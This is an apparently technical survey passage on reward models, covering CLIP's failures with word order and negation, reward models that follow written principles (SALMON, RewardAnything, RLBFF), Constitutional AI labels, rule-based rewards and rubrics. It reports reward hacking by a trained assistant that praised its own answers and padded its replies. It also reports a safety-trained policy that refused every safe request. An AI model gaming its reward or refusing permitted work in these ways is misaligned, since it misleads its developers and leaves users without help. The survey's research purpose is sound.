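ARO keeps the picture fixed and changes the caption, whereas a reward model has to compare different behaviours against a fixed text. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests both directions. Experts wrote 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", with a picture for each caption. A scorer passes the picture test if, for each caption in a pair, it scores the matching picture above the other one. This is a reversal test: it reverses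 the meaning of the text and checks whether the ranking of the pictures reverses too.

CLIP passed 10.5% of the picture tests, where the scorer has to choose the right picture for each of two captions. People passed 88.5%. Random scores would pass 25%, because they would rank the pictures differently under the two captions half the time, and half of those rankings would be right. Unless CLIP's reversals were wrong more often than right, it must have scored the same picture higher under both captions in at least 79% of the tests. CLIP passed 30.75% of the caption tests, where the scorer has to choose the right caption for each picture, so results from caption tests such as ARO may make a scorer look more steerable than it is. When both pictures came from one photo series, with the same people and background, CLIP passed none of the picture tests. Policies in training often produce behaviours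 that look about as similar as those pictures.

Some Winoground items test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual or nearly ungrammatical text. Even if CLIP had failed every one of these items for reasons unrelated to word order, they would account for less than half of its failures.

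### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, the scorer chooses among four descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny. CLIP chose correctly 39% of the time on one set of photographs, compared with 25% by chance.

The average combines very different results for affirmative and negative descriptions. On another set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description affirmed something and 3% of the time when it only denied something. The second figure is far worse than guessing, which makes sense if CLIP largely ignores the word "not". For a photograph of a dog, it would then score the false statement "this image does not include a dog" above the true statement "this image does not include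 a cat", because the false one mentions a dog.

Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated templates, filled them with different objects, and examined the resulting vectors. CLIP's vectors for the two kinds overlapped. ConCLIP, a version trained on negated captions from a fixed template, did separate affirmation from denial, but it gave denials of different objects nearly the same vector. It would be just as hard to steer, because changing "no cat" to "no dog" would hardly change the reward, even though "cat" and "no cat" are far apart. A text-only encoder separated affirmation from denial and also kept denials of different objects apart, so a single vector can hold both distinctions.

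Increasing CLIP's size from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not make it better at negation, whereas only the largest model worked for the kneeling humanoid.

### Proofs about CLIP-style spaces

Kang, Song and colleagues argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) that these failures follow from the geometry of the shared space of pictures and texts. They set out conditions for a good shared space and claim that a space that represents basic content correctly cannot also represent attribute binding (which attribute belongs to which object), spatial relations or negation.

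The argument about binding starts by deriving that the vector for a picture of two objects is the sum of their separate vectors, scaled to length 1. A red car is the car's vector moved a little towards "red". Before scaling, a red car with a black ball gives

car + red + ball + black,

and a black car with a red ball gives the same sum. If two behaviours have the same vector, D is zero and no steering text can separate them, so this result would carry over to rewards in full.

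The weak point is the first step. The stated condition only requires a picture of a car and a ball to match "car" and "ball" better than it matches absent objects. The exact sum comes from maximising those matches, which the condition doesn't require. A vector could satisfy the condition and still have a small extra component that records which colour belongs to which object. Kang and colleagues add random noise and find that the vectors for the two pictures stay almost identical, but a component shaped by training need not be random.

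Evidence from CLIP also counts against the exact sum. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), simple linear classifiers could recover the bindings from both CLIP's picture vectors and its text vectors. But the two encoders don't store the bindings in matching directions, which looks like a fault of training more than of geometry.

The other two proofs matter less for rewards. The proof about spatial relations depends on how similar certain pictures should be to each other, and a reward never compares two pictures' vectors directly. In the proof about negation, the vector for "not a chair" comes out as the exact opposite of the vector for a chair picture. Chair pictures then score −1 and all others slightly above 0, which is what a developer would want. The contradiction appears only if "not a chair" and "not a penguin" should also be more alike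 than "chair" and "penguin". A reward doesn't compare texts with each other either, so the proof does not rule out steering by negation.

### Training on harder alternatives

If training is at fault, adding harder wrong answers to the training batch should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further with word-swapped captions and with pictures that closely resembled the right one. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, up from CLIP's 63%, and 71% on attributes, up from 62%, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

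Alhamoud and colleagues did the same for negation, with about 70 million synthetic captions for about 10 million pictures. CLIP's accuracy on the four descriptions rose from 39% to 54%. Training it on the same pictures with their original captions instead lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%, so the gain came from the new captions.

Improvements of this kind don't spread far. Kang and colleagues compared several scorers on tests of all three abilities, and NegCLIP's training on swapped words did little for the first two and went with a lower score on negation:

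| Test (25% is chance in each) | CLIP | NegCLIP | Dense similarity map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attribute belongs to which object (CLEVR-bind) | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 31% | 33% | 64% |
| Negation (NegBench photographs) | 42% | 31% | 49% |

The researchers' own remedy is the dense similarity map. They keep a vector for every word and every small patch of the picture, compute the cosine between each word and each patch, and train a small network to turn this grid into a score. The grid preserves word order and layout, which single vectors blur. When they trained the small network and CLIP on the same synthetic pictures, the network reached 63% on spatial relations and CLIP stayed at chance. So even if a single vector could hold these distinctions, it is hard to train CLIP to put them there.

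### Reading the text and the picture together

A more radical remedy gives up the dot product between two separately computed vectors. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, turn the text into a question for a model that answers questions about pictures. Their score, VQAScore, is

P("Yes" | picture, "Does this figure show '[text]'? Please answer yes or no.").

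The model processes the words and the picture in one network, so the word "no" can change how the rest of the computation treats the cup. The rank limit disappears too, because there is no longer one fixed vector per behaviour and one per text. In the preferred version, the question also changes how the network represents the picture. In many other models, the picture comes first and the question cannot influence its representation.

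On Winoground and a similar benchmark, VQAScore scored two to five times as high as baselines such as CLIP and PickScore. PickScore and ImageReward passed only 12.5% and 15.3% of Winoground's picture tests, so training on human preferences evidently did little to make them sensitive to word order. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) also used VQAScore to select the highest-scoring of three to nine generated images. This improved people's ratings of how well the image matched the prompt, and by more than selecting with CLIP did.

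Joint reading takes more computation because a question-answering model has to process every picture again for each query, whereas a search engine can store one vector per picture and compare millions of them with a new query. This is a strong reason to keep CLIP for search but a weaker one for rewards, where the scorer usually processes each new behaviour only once, with one text.

Later models have come much closer to people in handling word order. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 69.75% on Winoground's strictest measure, which requires passing both the picture test and the caption test. CLIP scored 8% and people 85.5%. On ColorSwap, where the captions swap the colours of two objects, GPT-4.1 scored 91%. OpenAI has replaced this model several times since, so current models may well do better.

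The same work reports a higher figure for Winoground, 91.38%, from a measure that matches both captions to both pictures at once. This isn't comparable with the human 85.5%, because there are only two possible matchings and random guessing is right half the time. But it suggests a practical reward, the score for the wanted caption minus the score for the swapped one. If the right matching has the higher total score, the right picture also gets the higher reward. ZeST uses this subtraction for robot goals, and it requires a developer who can name the opposite of the goal.

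Negation has been harder to fix. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that read text and pictures together on 7,379 two-choice questions, and accuracy dropped sharply when the questions contained a negation. Within model families, performance first fell and then rose as the models got larger. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes negation as unresolved, even after models are trained on negated captions.

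Small changes to robot instructions also remain difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 was unreliable in the 2026 *RoboValue* tests, but the rank limit can't explain its errors because the model processes the instruction and the pictures together.

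## Training a reward model to follow written principles

When a network processes a written principle and a response together, any word of the principle can affect the score. The training data determines whether the words do affect it, and in the right direction. Ordinary preference data does not train a model to use a principle. If we attached a random principle to every pair, the label would stay the same whatever the principle was, and the model would do best by ignoring it.

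The data therefore needs pairs whose label changes with the principle. Suppose response A should beat B under one principle and lose to it under another. A model that ignores the text has the same gap d = r(A) − r(B) both times, so its total Bradley–Terry loss is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d).

This is smallest at d = 0, where both responses get the same score, and the model can only lower it further by using the text. But if A wins under nine principles out of ten, a model that ignores the principles is right 90% of the time. For the same reason, high accuracy on a test of following principles means little until we know how often a model would be right without seeing them.

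### Letting one principle decide the label

For SALMON, Sun and colleagues generated data of this kind with a language model as the labeller:

1. The language model writes two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts.
2. The same model compares the responses under each of ten principles, such as "Concise", "Ethical" and "Creative". This gives a score difference for each principle.
3. The software draws some of the principles at random and replaces some of those with a negative version, which reverses the sign of their score differences.
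4. The principle with the largest difference decides which response counts as better.
5. The reward model trains to score that response higher when its input contains the drawn principles.

Their worked example draws three principles and negates "Ethical":

| Principle | Score of A | Score of B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | 2, after reversing −2 |
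| Specific | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The negated principle, "Ethical," has the largest difference, so A is labeled the better response. If "Ethical" had stayed positive, its difference would still have been the largest, but B would have been labeled better. Because negating one principle reverses the label for the same pair, a model whose scores don't depend on the principles can't fit both labels.

Letting a single principle decide the label is crude. With "Ethical" positive, B leads by 2 on one principle and A leads by 1 on each of the other two, so they tie overall. The label still records a win for B, although according to the reward model's input, a good response should meet all the criteria. The lists also don't rank the principles, so the model isn't trained on texts that make one principle more important than another.

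The negative versions of the principles vary in quality. Under the negative version of "Ethical", the AI should avoid content that is free from harmful material, which is the opposite of the original. The positive version of "Concise" calls for an efficient, succinct answer, but under the negative version the response should "circumvent directly addressing the task", which is evasion rather than the opposite of concision. The label still comes from the reversed concision score. If A answers a question directly in two sentences and B answers it directly in two pages, B is labeled as preferred under the negative principle, even though neither response evades the question. The model may then learn to favor longer responses when a principle calls for evasion.

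### What the principles changed

Before this stage, the reward model had trained on 160,000 of Anthropic's human preference pairs and 160,000 pairs from SHP, a Stanford dataset, without any principles. Sun and colleagues compared that earlier model with the finished one under three sets of principles. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better response scored higher:

| Principles in the input | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Pairs with added self-praise |
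|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier model) | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| Helpfulness | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Harmlessness | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| Against self-comment | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |

Replacing the helpfulness principles with harmlessness principles raised accuracy on harmlessness by 7.1 points and lowered it on helpfulness by 12.9, so the text clearly affected the scores. But when each set of principles was used on its own test, accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than the earlier model's on helpfulness and 0.9 higher on harmlessness. Each set had a larger effect on the other test, where it lowered accuracy. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one.

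The last column uses the helpfulness pairs with an added sentence calling the response helpful, accurate and safe. The sentence was presumably added to the worse response in each pair, since the accuracies are very low. The finished model wrongly preferred the self-praising response far more often than the earlier model did, unless its principles warned against this. This is plausibly because the finished model had learned to look for the qualities named in its principles, and the added sentence names several of them.

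Principles against self-comment, such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response", raised accuracy from 17.3% to 89.8%. On ordinary helpfulness pairs, accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 69.8%. None of the ten training principles mentions self-comment, so the gain is good evidence that the model could apply a principle it had not trained on. However, the test is easy in one respect, because the same sentence appears in every pair and a model that penalised it would always be right.

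### Principles added during the policy's training

The test with self-praise came from a real problem. Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train an assistant called Dromedary-2, and in early runs they found three kinds of reward hacking:

- It gave high-level advice instead of concrete solutions.
- It praised its own answers.
- It taught too much, for example by adding similar worked examples after solving a maths problem.

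They wrote one principle against each habit and added these to the reward model's input, alongside three principles drawn at random for each prompt from a new list of 14. They describe the additions as markedly effective, but their figures measure the reward model's accuracy, not how often the assistant still showed these habits.

The researchers also adjusted the reward directly, outside the written principles, with a bonus for long answers to general questions, a penalty for long answers to reasoning questions, and a bonus for answering in the user's language. The length bonus would have worked against a principle that favored brevity.

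In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three policies from one base model, each with a different list of principles, and gave them a multiple-choice test. Each list slightly raised the score it targeted: helpfulness rose from 90% to 92%, harmlessness from 91% to 93%, and honesty from 77% to 80%. The side effects were larger, with scores in the test's "other" category falling from 88% to 77% under both the helpfulness and the harmlessness principles.

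### Ranked lists and reinforcement learning

The recipe in *RewardAnything* uses more principles, ranks whole lists of responses, and trains the reward model itself by reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote 200 principles by hand about content, structure, tone, logic and style. One example is "Encourage detailed responses with relevant, illustrative examples". They used 150 principles for training and kept 50 for RABench, their test of principle-following, which they built as follows:

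1. They combined the 50 principles with prompts about chat, coding, maths and safety from an older benchmark.
2. Ten language models answered the prompts, with instructions to follow the principle.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle, and also ranked the responses.
4. An algorithm merged the four judges' rankings.
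5. Two people checked each merged ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted.

The merging algorithm looks for the longest list of responses, taken in one judge's order, on which enough judges agree (for example, three out of four). Suppose one judge ranks four responses A, B, C, D, and three judges agree on the order of A, B and D but not on the place of C. The algorithm keeps A, B, D and, in the published pseudocode, then appends C, so a disputed response can come last even if some judges consider it good. The people checking RABench could reject such a ranking, but nobody checked the training data.

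RABench has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The training set has about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, learned from these lists by trial and error. Here the reward model is itself the policy, and each evaluation it writes is one attempt. It makes 20 attempts for the same input, and each one earns a reward of

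0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy.

The format part checks, among other things, that the output contains reasoning and that the scores agree with the ranking. The accuracy part compares the output with the judges' merged verdict in four ways. It penalises reversed pairs, compares the overall spread of the scores, gives partial credit for scores close to the right ones, and measures how well the whole ranking and its top places match.

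The penalty for reversing a pair grows with the difference in quality. Suppose the right scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Reversing A and B brings a larger penalty than reversing B and C, because A and B differ by 3 points and B and C by only 1. This suits a reward model, since a policy will exploit a large error more than a small one.

### How much comes from reading the principle

The finished model ordered 81.9% of RABench's pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before this training and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. Both the finished model and GPT-4.1 had an advantage, because GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges that labeled the benchmark and the finished model trained on labels from the same four judges. Some of the finished model's gain may come from learning the judges' shared preferences.

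The researchers also removed parts of the recipe one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.9% |
| Without the reward for format | 78.5% |
| With exact matches instead of graded credit for accuracy | 78.2% |
| Without written reasoning when scoring | 73.9% |
| With pairs instead of ranked lists | 73.2% |
| Without principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| With supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

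A model without access to the principle was right 67.4% of the time, so the principle accounts for about 14.5 of the 81.9 points. Guessing would give 50%, so more than half of the 31.9-point advantage over guessing can be achieved without the principle. FsfairX, an ordinary reward model with no training in following principles, reached 71.4%.

This is probably because of how the researchers made the responses. All ten language models tried to follow the principle, but they differed a lot in ability. The stronger ones presumably wrote responses that were both better in general and closer to the principle, so general quality predicts much of the ranking. The test would depend more on the text of the principle if some responses had followed the opposite principle.

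Supervised training made the model worse. The researchers suggest that it memorised the examples, and they compare this version to SALMON. The two are only loosely similar, because SALMON's reward model learned to give a single score from comparisons of responses, while this version learned to imitate a written evaluation. The result is better evidence about how to train a model that writes evaluations than about SALMON.

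One printed example shows how literally the finished model can apply a principle. The principle calls for gentle teasing, and the user asks how best to steal a PlayStation. A serious refusal with legal alternatives got 1 out of 5. A response that opened with a joke and then listed tools for the theft got 2, and two playful responses that discouraged stealing got 4 and 5. The writer of the principle would want the two high scores but probably not the two low ones, since a request for humour hardly means that a list of tools for theft should beat a refusal. The model's standing instructions put the principle above usual preferences but also forbid endorsing harmful content. When the model ranked the same responses, it put the refusal above the list of tools, which contradicts its scores. If a developer used the scores as rewards, the list of tools would still get a higher reward than the refusal.

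### One principle for a safer assistant

The researchers then used a single new principle to train an assistant, again starting from Qwen3-8B. Under this principle, the reward model should favour refusals of harmful requests, avoid refusals of safe ones, and prefer a gentle refusal with alternatives over a blunt one. They used 2,000 prompts from a public safety dataset and no preference labels. For comparison, they trained a second assistant in the same way with Skywork, an ordinary reward model that does well on safety tests.

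They tested both on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts. The assistant trained with the principle refused slightly fewer safe prompts than either the original model or the Skywork version. It still refused most unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals were sympathetic and offered alternatives. GPT-4.1 also preferred its writing on a general test.

The assistant therefore changed in the way the principle described. But the two reward models differ in their training data and in whether they reason before scoring, as well as in whether they are given a principle. A better control would have been the same reward model with a different principle, such as a preference for brief refusals. If the resulting assistant had refused briefly, we could attribute the difference to the principle's wording. The experiment also tested only one principle, so it can't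 show how often a written principle has its intended effect.

The researchers report separately that principles with clear priorities work better than bare lists of qualities.

### Principles taken from people's comments

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started from existing human comments on about 40,000 pairs of responses. They prompted a language model to list the qualities each comment mentions, quote the relevant words, and record whether the response had each quality. For example, a complaint about missing explanations in a program becomes "includes inline comments: no".

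Filtering removed qualities that a response had only partly, and kept a quality only if all the other people who commented on the response had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million items to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. They contain 1,414 different principles. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted item 89% of the time.

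Most of these principles are much simpler than those in *RewardAnything*. More than half are a single word, such as "clarity", and very few describe a trade-off or a condition. Having more principles therefore doesn't mean that the model was trained on more complicated ones.

The reward model reads the conversation, the response and one principle, and predicts whether the response satisfies it. The reward is

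r = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

If the two probabilities add up to 1 and p is the probability of "Yes", this equals log(p / (1 − p)). The reward is 0 at p = 0.5, 2.2 at p = 0.9 and 4.6 at p = 0.99. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it has a meaningful zero, where the model gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability. This version needs only one word of output, and the researchers report that it takes less than 0.1 seconds per task, compared with more than 10 seconds for models that reason first.

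PrincipleBench tests how well reward models follow principles. It consists of 487 pairs of responses with human labels. For each pair, three people agreed that one response satisfied the principle and the other didn't. The seven principles are clarity, accuracy, relevance, avoiding repetition, using the right language, including the essential information, and meeting the prompt's requirements.

On PrincipleBench, the model that reads the principle scored 91.6%, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data, which reads no principle, scored 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. The largest gain was on repetition, where accuracy rose from 89.7% to 100%. All seven principles name qualities that people generally like, so the response that satisfies the principle is usually the better one. The benchmark therefore shows that the model can recognise these qualities, but it has few pairs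 that test steering, where the principle and general quality favour different responses.

*RewardAnything*'s model got only 73.5% on PrincipleBench. Part of the reason is that Wang and colleagues require a model that compares responses to choose the right one in both orders. On JudgeBench, a test with difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, the same model was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. Order can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning version of Wang and colleagues' own model scores each response separately and still got only 83.8% on PrincipleBench. They suspect that models trained to reason about maths and code give too much weight to correctness, even when the principle is about something else. So written reasoning, which helped on RABench, may also make a model follow the principle less closely.

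They also corrected the score that *RewardAnything* reports on RM-Bench, a test that includes correct but plain answers paired with wrong but elaborate ones. The reported 86.4% is an average over individual examples, while other models' scores are averages over four subject areas. Averaged over subject areas, the score is 83.1%.

The choice of principle affects the model's accuracy. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" for every question, instead of choosing a principle for each type of question, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench and from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems, they chose "ethical compliance" and don't explain why. It gave 74.5% on those problems, compared with 69.4% for "accuracy of information". JudgeBench has only a few hundred questions in total, so the difference may be chance. If it's real, a principle about ethics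 helped the model recognise correct reasoning better than one about accuracy did, which a reader wouldn't expect from their wording.

They also trained a policy with the reasoning version. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, while a policy trained with the Bradley–Terry model scored 47.5%. The two reward models differ both in whether they reason and in whether they read a principle, so the gain can't be attributed to principles alone.

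### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A reward model can choose the response that satisfies a principle for reasons unrelated to the principle. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem in models that write a critique before choosing between two responses, by comparing these critiques with human ones. Even leading models of the time wrote a flawed critique for about 20–30% of their correct verdicts, and one 7-billion-parameter reward model did so for 44%.

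Correct answers to maths problems rarely came with invalid reasoning. The researchers point out that a model can often guess the right verdict in a comparison, which has only two possible answers, while a maths problem has many. Reinforcement learning then rewards the bad critique along with the correct verdict. These models weren't following a user's principle, but training on verdicts about principles has the same weakness. The format reward in *RewardAnything* checks that the model gives its reasoning, but doesn't check whether it is right.

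Their remedy is to reward the critique as well:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λs if the verdict is right, where s is 1 if the critique's main points match the human critique well enough, and 0 otherwise

The number λ sets how much the critique counts toward the reward. Rewarding both the critique and the verdict gave more accurate verdicts than rewarding the verdict alone, in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The measure is imperfect because it counts a valid criticism as a mismatch if the person didn't think of it.

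Another way to make a model use the written criteria is to train it to reread them. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) trains a scorer for scientific writing on several tasks, each with its own rubric. In a second stage, the software removes the model's score, keeps its reasoning, and prompts it to reread the criteria before scoring again. Training rewards the model most for correcting a wrong score and penalizes it most for abandoning a right one.

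### From single principles to rubrics

Much of the work in 2026 gives the scorer a rubric with several criteria. Some are hard rules that anyone can check, such as a length limit, and others are principles that need judgment, such as clarity. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt that tests criteria separately by giving a judge two responses and one criterion, with instructions to ignore its own preferences and every other criterion.

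Principles seem to be less reliable than hard rules for judging responses. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge compares responses by hard rules first and uses the average score on the principles to break ties. About 41–42% of pairs tied on the hard rules, and the principle score was higher for the better response in only 58–59% of those, not much better than chance. The tied pairs may have been the hardest to tell apart, and a model wrote the rubrics, so some may have left out what people cared about. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a more basic fault, which it calls vacuous credit, where judges give a high score on a criterion even though the response lacks the information or action that the criterion requires.

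Some scorers also receive instructions for applying the rubric. The template for these instructions in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives every principle a condition for when it applies, an example, and a mistake to avoid. The instructions must also include guidance on weighing the criteria, which SALMON's lists lacked, and require the reward model to choose exactly one winner.

*AdaPRA* (2026) extends principle-following to AI agents that carry out long data-science tasks. Its reward model judges the agent's steps and the files it produces. The model receives a rubric as input and can also revise it. Revising the rubric may help when the original criteria don't fit the task, but the reward may then depend on criteria the developer never wrote.

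## Prompting a language model to judge by a constitution or rubric

A prompted judge receives the steering text as an instruction and can supply rewards without being trained to score. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as the judge to train agents for simple games and negotiations.

### A prompt as the reward function

The prompt had four parts: the rules of the task, the user's objective, a text record of what happened, and a question asking whether what happened met the objective. Software turned the model's answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

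In one experiment, GPT-3 had to name the outcomes of a two-player game that satisfied a well-known objective, such as equality or total welfare. Its answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 19% when the prompt omitted the objective. Agents trained with these answers as their reward chose a correct outcome 88% of the time, compared with 54% when the prompt omitted the objective. The agents scored higher than GPT-3 because they needed to find only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 scored zero if it included any wrong one.

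Stating the objective in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy by 48 percentage points when the games had their usual payoffs, but by only 36 when the researchers reassigned the payoffs to different actions. They suspect that the usual versions were in GPT-3's training data. If so, the same wording of the objective worked better when the behaviour being judged was familiar.

Kwon and colleagues also ran a small reversal test on trained agents. Ten people each chose a negotiating style, such as "polite" or "stubborn", and labelled three example negotiations "yes" or "no" with a short explanation. The researchers trained one agent with these labels in the prompt and another with the labels flipped. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the first agent's match to their chosen style at 3.72 and the second's at 1.56. Flipping the labels clearly changed the agents' behaviour, but the test reversed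 examples rather than a written description of the style. When the researchers varied the prompt for "stubborn", the quality of the explanations affected accuracy more than the choice of synonym did.

### How a principle becomes a label

In Constitutional AI, the judge's answers become training data for a separate reward model. Bai and colleagues produced each label as follows:

1. The policy writes two responses, A and B, to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
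2. The software draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. A language model receives the conversation, the principle and both responses as a multiple-choice question, after some worked examples.
4. The software takes the log-probabilities of the answers "(A)" and "(B)" and rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.

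Suppose the log-probabilities are −1.2 for A and −1.9 for B. The probabilities are then 0.30 and 0.15, and the remaining 0.55 belongs to other continuations. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives A 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67, which is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A scored higher.

The reward model trains on the soft label with the loss

−0.67 · log σ(d) − 0.33 · log σ(−d),

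where d is the reward for A minus the reward for B. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.67, which means d = 0.7. That is exactly the difference between the two log-probabilities, so a mild preference in the judge becomes a mild difference in reward. With a hard label, the loss would keep falling as d grew, and training would push the two rewards further apart however unsure the judge had been. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels, probably because the judge's probabilities matched its actual accuracy fairly well.

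The researchers also had the judge reason in writing before answering. The reasoning usually ended by naming the winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. They therefore limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, where a label of 0.6 corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41. The drawback is that slight and flagrant violations of a principle get the same label whenever the judge is confident about both.

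### What it takes to change a sentence

The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. It never receives the principles as input, so changing one means relabelling the comparisons it was used for and retraining the reward model. Each principle was used to label about one in 16 of the harmlessness comparisons, so changing one would require about 11,400 new labels.

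The averaging also dilutes an edit to any one principle, so a single sentence gives the developer little control. Suppose that for a certain kind of pair, 15 principles give response A a label of 0.6 and the last gives it 0.9. The average is 0.62, for a reward gap of 0.48. If the developer reverses the last principle, so that its label falls to 0.1, the average falls to 0.57 and the gap to 0.28. A still gets the higher reward, although the judge followed the reversed principle perfectly. This stability is useful if one principle is badly worded, and Bai and colleagues found that mixing 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one.

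Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. Part of this advantage came from a change of instructions. The human labels were collected when workers tended to reward evasive answers, but the workers who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objections. The principles already included this newer aim.

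Other researchers use AI labels without a constitution, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which an off-the-shelf language model labelled the pairs. For summaries and dialogue, the results were about as good as those from human labels. In a second version, the language model scored each response directly while the policy trained. This removes the separate reward model, and new instructions can take effect the next time the language model scores a response.

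### Checking rules during training

OpenAI's rule-based rewards also keep the text in use while the policy trains. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology". For each response, a language model acting as grader gives the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

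R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where R₀ comes from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, each φ is mostly one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight.

Suppose a polite refusal has an R₀ of 1.0 and a judgmental one has 1.3. The grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.05 for the first and 0.95 for the second. With a weight of −2 on that probability, the totals are 0.9 and −0.6, so the polite refusal scores higher. The researchers fitted the weights on synthetic responses whose correct ranking followed from the rules, and aimed for a gap of at least 1 between the scores of a better and a worse response. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

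They compared three policies, which people familiar with the safety rules then evaluated:

| Training signal | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The F1 score, which combines the two columns, was 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human labels. But human labels prevented more unsafe answers, so whether the rules are better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal.

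A reward model can fail to learn the instructions its annotators were given. The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained with human safety labels refused every safe request in their test. The annotators had detailed guidelines, but their comparisons included too few examples of a refusal ranked low on a safe request, so the reward model could not learn the rule against such refusals. A grader that checks the rule each time it scores a response avoids this problem.

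The effect of written rules depends on the ability of the model that grades with them. On a set of hand-labelled examples, accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. Policies trained with the same rules but smaller graders refused more safe requests.

The score also depends on how the developer extracts it from the model. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that when Llama 3 was prompted to rate how well a response followed a rule on a scale from 0 to 1, it nearly always output 0, 0.5 or 1. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave much finer scores. The researchers used P(Yes) − P(No) because some rules don't apply to a given question, such as a rule about animal protection when the question is about cybercrime. Both probabilities are then low, so the score stays close to zero.

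### A separate rubric for each prompt

Safety rules apply to many prompts, but a good answer to a medical question has requirements specific to that question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion has a label, which the researchers converted into a weight: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.9 for "Pitfall", 0.7 for "Important" and 0.3 for "Optional". Pitfall criteria are worded positively, such as "The response avoids misinformation".

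They computed the reward in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the weight of all criteria. For example, if a rubric has one criterion of each kind and a response fails only the optional criterion, the reward is 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90. If it fails only the pitfall criterion, the reward is 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. In the implicit version, the judge receives the whole rubric with its labels and gives one score from 1 to 10.

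The implicit version produced the best policies overall. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy whose judge gave a score without a rubric. HealthBench grades with rubrics written by doctors, which may favour this kind of training, but the implicit version also brought a 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its drawback for steering is that the developer can no longer calculate what changing a label from "Optional" to "Essential" will do, because the judge weighs the criteria.

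In a further experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and varied the source of the rubric:

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
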